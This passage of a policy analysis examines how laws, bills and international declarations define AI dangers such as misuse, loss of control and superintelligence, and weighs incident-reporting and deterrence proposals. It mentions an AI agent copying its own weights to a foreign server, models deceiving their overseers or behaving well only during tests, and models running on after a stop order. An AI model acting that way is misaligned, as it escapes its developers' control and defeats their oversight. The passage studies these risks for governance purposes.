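The EU code covers the case best because it lists a model copying out its own weights as an example of a breach. Under the code's general definition of loss of control, which concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, officials would have argued about whether two hours was long enough to qualify. SB 53's deception category could also apply, but only if the agent deceived its developer to get round the company's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a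 way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### The superintelligence bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence. One covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

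Officials could already disagree about whether current models meet the first definition, because models that outperform nearly everybody at mathematics and programming still get some ordinary office work wrong. The wording may also have changed. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as covering systems that exceed human ability, with no mention of systems that only match it.

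The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these characteristics and would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to hack into computers.

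Reason, a libertarian magazine that generally opposes regulation, argues that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' own press release, in which they announced that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason also mentions an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. It is unclear whether twice as fast counts as "greatly", which matters to engineers because the penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations and can reach 20 years in prison.

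The sponsors could reply that they intend the ban to cover some current systems, because it has to catch dangerous ones early. They also wanted to pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written clear rules. The bill is therefore clear about who decides, and even clearer about the consequences, but it leaves much open about which systems qualify. It is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

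A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have NIST track AI's role in building better AI, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Setting a threshold for "greatly accelerate" would require this kind of data. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

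### The Paris Call

Governments have also tried to act together. More than twenty leaders backed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September. They wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They proposed no thresholds, so the institution would have to set some before it could convene states on that basis.

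President Macron hosted the next attempt in Paris on 9 November. The *Paris Call*, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces in full, promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Developers pledged to build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That wording leaves room for developers to decline testing they consider inappropriate.

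The signatories also saw value in sharing information about "AI control incidents" and in aligning how they classify them, in effect acknowledging that they had no shared classification yet. Canadian and French officials might both want to hear about the agent that copied itself to a foreign server, but the text does not require either government to treat it as an incident. As with critical infrastructure at the UN, the text leaves much to national authorities, who set or recognise the safety standards that companies promise to meet.

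Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the Call contained no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it. The list of members is slightly uncertain, because Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government listed nine of each, including Britain and Japan.

### Which risks have sharp definitions

The table gives the most exact public text for each of five dangers and what it leaves open.

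| Danger | Most exact text | Who wrote it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | SB 53, with developers' capability thresholds | Legislators and companies | How likely the harm must be |
| AI carries out or assists a major cyber attack | The same | Legislators and companies | How to measure a model's contribution |
| A model escapes its developer's control | The EU code's incident rules | Independent experts | Escapes that fit no listed example |
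| Superintelligence | The Sanders and Casar bill, which is not law | Two members of Congress | Which systems already qualify |
| A hostile state builds or uses dangerous AI | None | Nobody, in public | Everything except the warning |

Misuse by people is defined more precisely than loss of control, partly because legislators could borrow from existing categories of weapon and crime. The EU's rule about copied weights suggests that drafters can make progress on loss of control by defining one observable event at a time. Apart from the Pentagon's rules for its own weapons, the most exact texts come from people outside the security establishment and are mainly rules for companies. None of these texts specifies which uses of AI against the United States or Britain would bring a response.

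## What the histories predict for advanced AI, and where the comparison fails

If the pattern of the three histories holds, officials will define AI dangers precisely where someone has to carry out a duty, and will stay vague where a government would have to commit to using force. The four explanations add more specific expectations. The table gives five predictions, with rough odds that each will still hold at the end of 2028.

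| Prediction | Main reason | December 2026 | What would refute it | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws will define misuse of AI more exactly than loss of control | Lawmakers can reuse old categories of weapon and crime | Mostly true | A law with a measurable test of losing control, while help with weapons still has none | 60% |
| Public threat assessments will set no threshold for an AI danger | Nobody has to act on an assessment | True so far | A threshold of harm or capability in an American or British assessment | 90% |
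| No state will publish the point at which it would attack a rival's AI project | Vagueness may deter, and it keeps options open | True so far | A published threshold that outsiders could apply | 90% |
| The United States and China will share labels for AI dangers but not definitions | A loose label suits partners who disagree | Partly true | A joint definition with a threshold | 85% |
| Duties to report incidents or halt systems will bring more exact definitions | Someone has to decide each case | Too early to tell | Two years of reports under laws that still rely on adjectives | 60% |

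The odds are judgements. The predictions that are already true deserve little credit, because anyone who had read the current laws could have written them.

The prediction about misuse could easily fail. California's SB 53 covers weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, so legislators are ahead on misuse only in how much detail they give. Some companies also focus more on misuse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Microsoft's framework tracked weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy, and called for a better justification for leaving out loss of control. But an engineer can time how long an AI system keeps running after a stop order, whereas nobody has settled how much help with a weapon is "meaningful". A law requiring systems to stop on command might therefore define loss of control more exactly than misuse.

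The prediction about labels got some early support in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House statement in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The new term does not specify which incidents officials should report. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem across the United States, the EU and China, which all talk about safety, risk and accountability but have rules that remain "fundamentally divergent".

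The history of nuclear power partly supports the prediction about reporting. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant led to a research programme and, five years later, to new fire safety rules (Ortega 2025, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*). The cyber reporting law is less encouraging, since its draft rule still relied on vague words like "substantial" and "serious".

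The best test of the ignorance explanation would be an AI danger that researchers learn to measure well but that no law covers. If officials define it precisely anyway, knowledge probably mattered more than the need to act.

### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

Officials waited years for cyber attacks they could study, but AI companies usually test a major model's dangerous abilities around the time they release it. Ortega notes that OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyber attacks and weapons in 2024 and rated a later system a medium risk within about seven months. Nobody could have detected that change so quickly by waiting for attacks. Regular testing should help officials define AI threats faster than they defined cyber threats.

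The measurements are rough, though. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI, says developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Users can also extend a model's abilities after training by connecting it to other software.

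A test that is easy to apply may miss the danger. One person interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the feared runaway improvement. The 2004 smallpox law had this fault because its test was genetic similarity, which arguably covered a vaccine.

Private firms also hold most of the evidence. Foreign radar operators can see a satellite break up, but a company's own logs may be the only record that an AI system disobeyed its engineers. The company has an interest in how officials classify the event. Synthetic biology is a partial precedent, because DNA manufacturers see suspicious orders before officials do. A precise definition of AI threats may do little good unless regulators can also inspect the logs.

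AI may also advance faster than governments can define its threats. Even in biology, where the interval was the shortest of the three, eight years passed between the warning and the first operational definition. Suppose the computation needed for a given AI ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ after eight years, and a law that kept its threshold at 10²⁶ would miss it by a factor of 256. Regulators can reduce this problem if the law lets them revise the threshold or, as in the EU, designate models that fall below it.

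*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, illustrates how badly planners can misjudge the pace of technical progress. In a competition to predict protein structures, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, predictions would have matched laboratory measurements in the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold came close within a few years. Meanwhile, the US Navy is taking eleven years to build the first of a new class of submarines, which it plans to use until late in the century.

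Finally, advanced AI may pose a threat without any adversary behind it. Rendall and colleagues regard two of the dangers of an AI race, being overtaken and stumbling into war, as familiar from earlier arms races, but they regard losing control of the technology as new. Generous and colleagues warn that a powerful AI system outside human control "might be impossible to deter or threaten". In that case, strategic ambiguity would be useless because there would be nobody to deter.

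Biology is again the closest comparison, since its rules cover accidents as well as attacks, and the scientists who made the vaccine-resistant mousepox virus meant no harm. But Generous and colleagues cite research in which AI models deceived their human overseers, a problem biologists do not face with viruses. If a model behaves well only during tests, officials could misclassify it even with a precise threshold.

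### Reporting AI incidents

Ortega, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, proposes a reporting system modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biology. It has four steps:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case". This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat.
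2. After release, any event that weakens a claim in that document counts as an incident.
3. The developer tells a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if one is needed.
4. The agency can investigate the cause and order developers to change their procedures.

For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a technical user without cyber security expertise intercept communications inside critical infrastructure. If staff then find the model giving someone step-by-step help with such an attack on an electricity substation, they have to report it, even if the attack fails.

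Ortega contrasts this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" several kinds of serious harm. An employee who discovers a plan to flood a water plant's computers with traffic may not know whether serious harm is plausible, particularly if no water engineer is on call. Under Ortega's system, the employee would instead check the event against the developer's existing claims. The system also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to report that a backup containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor would melt down.

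The proposal answers all four questions that a threat definition has to answer, and it attaches a duty to the answers. But much of the vagueness remains, now in the developer's claims. Two employees could still disagree about whether the model's help was meaningful, and Ortega sets no standard of evidence for deciding when an event "weakens" a claim. A developer could also report less by making fewer claims. Ortega suggests that the agency review each document to prevent this.

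The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would miss an AI agent that escaped during internal testing. Ortega notes, though, that developers could write similar documents for systems they use internally. A short list of events that always count would help with the vague cases. The nuclear rules have such a list, which includes any activation of a reactor's emergency cooling.

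### Threatening a rival's AI project

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival approaching dominance through AI would threaten to disrupt the project. It could start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyber attacks, physical strikes and eventually wider hostilities. The main red line would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

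Critics doubt that a state could apply this line. MIRI expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, so a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal underestimates how hard it is to watch a foreign project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence requires clearly communicated red lines that states can monitor.

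Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyber attack has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example. They want to begin with ambiguous lines and clarify them through talks, inspections and, if those fail, limited sabotage.

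The cyber record supports them only for the worst attacks. Hiding a line works only if the attacker expects a large enough penalty. MIRI argues that sabotage would probably delay an AI project without ending it, while a successful project might bring lasting dominance. If so, a hidden line could encourage a rival to continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined rival would have to divert money from research to protection.

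MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. The IAEA treats plutonium similarly, with inspectors counting material because they can't see intentions. Chips would be easier to monitor than automated research, but restricting them would also delay useful AI, and the right limit would change as methods improved.

Washington and Beijing may find it easier to start with acts that neither wants. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals from a dialogue run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested forbidding AI systems from deciding on their own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the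 phrase to justify different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

These rules are narrow, like the pledge on missile tests, but Russia and China voted against even that pledge. Definitions also help little in a crisis if officials won't talk. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon, and a call about a runaway AI system might go unanswered too.

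### The dispute over "safety" in defence

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that vague definitions of AI safety are displacing existing, precise ones. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of the AI industry. They point out that engineers have long judged nuclear plants and weapons against an accepted level of risk. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI companies and safety organisations have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without an agreed level of risk. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism" and fear that it will let armed forces adopt AI that would fail the traditional standards.

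Part of this criticism is convincing. Starr's limit combines harm with likelihood, whereas SB 53 uses a death count but sets no minimum probability, and Ortega gives no number for an "unacceptable" threat. Officials have also loosened a precise definition before, when the 2026 biology policy dropped its list of 15 agents.

However, engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail because many pumps have failed, but nobody has a comparable record of advanced AI systems escaping human control. The old standards therefore work better for an AI system that helps select targets, which an army can test thousands of times, than for a rare catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West also attribute the loose terms to self-interest and arms-race rhetoric, but some developers may use them because they don't yet know how to write more precise ones.

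### A threat to the nation or to humanity?

Tom Johansmeyer thinks governments are treating AI as a security threat too early. His 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *AI and Cyber*, compares the alarm about AI's effect on cyber security with the alarm about "cyber war", which two RAND analysts said in 1993 was coming. Johansmeyer argues that the fear then was greater than the evidence justified, and that the same mistake now could cause needless escalation, especially if states turn to deterrence. He takes the frequent use of "could" and "may" in AI warnings as a sign that their writers have little experience to draw on.

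The history of "cyber Pearl Harbor" supports much of this. But some of the old warnings later came partly true, and the data-extortion operation of August 2025 showed that hackers were already using AI. It is also honest to write "may" when evidence is thin, provided the writer makes clear what may happen.

Officials can also treat AI as a security issue without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. Some government texts named an adversary and justified exceptional measures, while others described more diffuse risks and called for monitoring and regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour the language of risk because they expect it to lead to more lasting cooperation. Their study can't show that it does, because it examines the texts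 and not their effects. But the histories give one reason to agree with them, which is that a minister can denounce an adversary without defining anything, while a regulator has to decide what to monitor.

The technical organisations tended to present AI as a threat to everyone. Scholars call treating a danger as a threat to all humanity, or to another group larger than a state, macrosecuritisation. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why it repeatedly fails. In the abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that the outcome depends mainly on the great powers. They can act together if they see a danger to humanity, but macrosecuritisation fails when they fear one another more. His cases were the 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI since 2014.

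Writers on AI have used this argument against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay urged the United States to develop superintelligence before China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that equating a lead in AI with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The powers may also disagree about the danger itself. When scientists first built nuclear weapons, people disagreed about whether the weapons were an existential threat, according to *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a forum post that builds on Sears's work.

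Even if the major powers come to share a fear of AI, they may not define what they fear. Distrust delayed the Chemical Weapons Convention but also led negotiators to include inspectors and exact lists of controlled substances, which the Biological Weapons Convention still lacks. Rivalry might likewise delay an AI agreement but make it more precise.

### Preparing for classes of threat

Generous and colleagues would not wait for exact definitions. They argue that it is often easier to give useful warning of a class of threats than to work out how an enemy would create a particular one. They also think a list of separate dangers could mislead planners into thinking that dealing with each one would be enough. They want laboratories to use AI to search for new threats on a large scale, and armed forces to prepare many ways of responding to an attack.

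Threats that were on nobody's list, such as Covid-19 and the leaked emails of 2016, have often surprised officials. But a broad class of threats can also cover almost any spending, as the Pentagon found when it tried to add up its cyber budget in 2011. All three writers have ties to Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that would probably do the searching.

Broad preparation works best for measures that help against many dangers, such as spare vaccine capacity or faster software updates. Fines, reporting duties and military strikes need more exact definitions, because people have to know which cases they apply to. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a broad ban with exact schedules of chemicals. An AI law could similarly require developers to report any serious loss of control and list a few events that always count, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server or continuing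 to run after a stop order.
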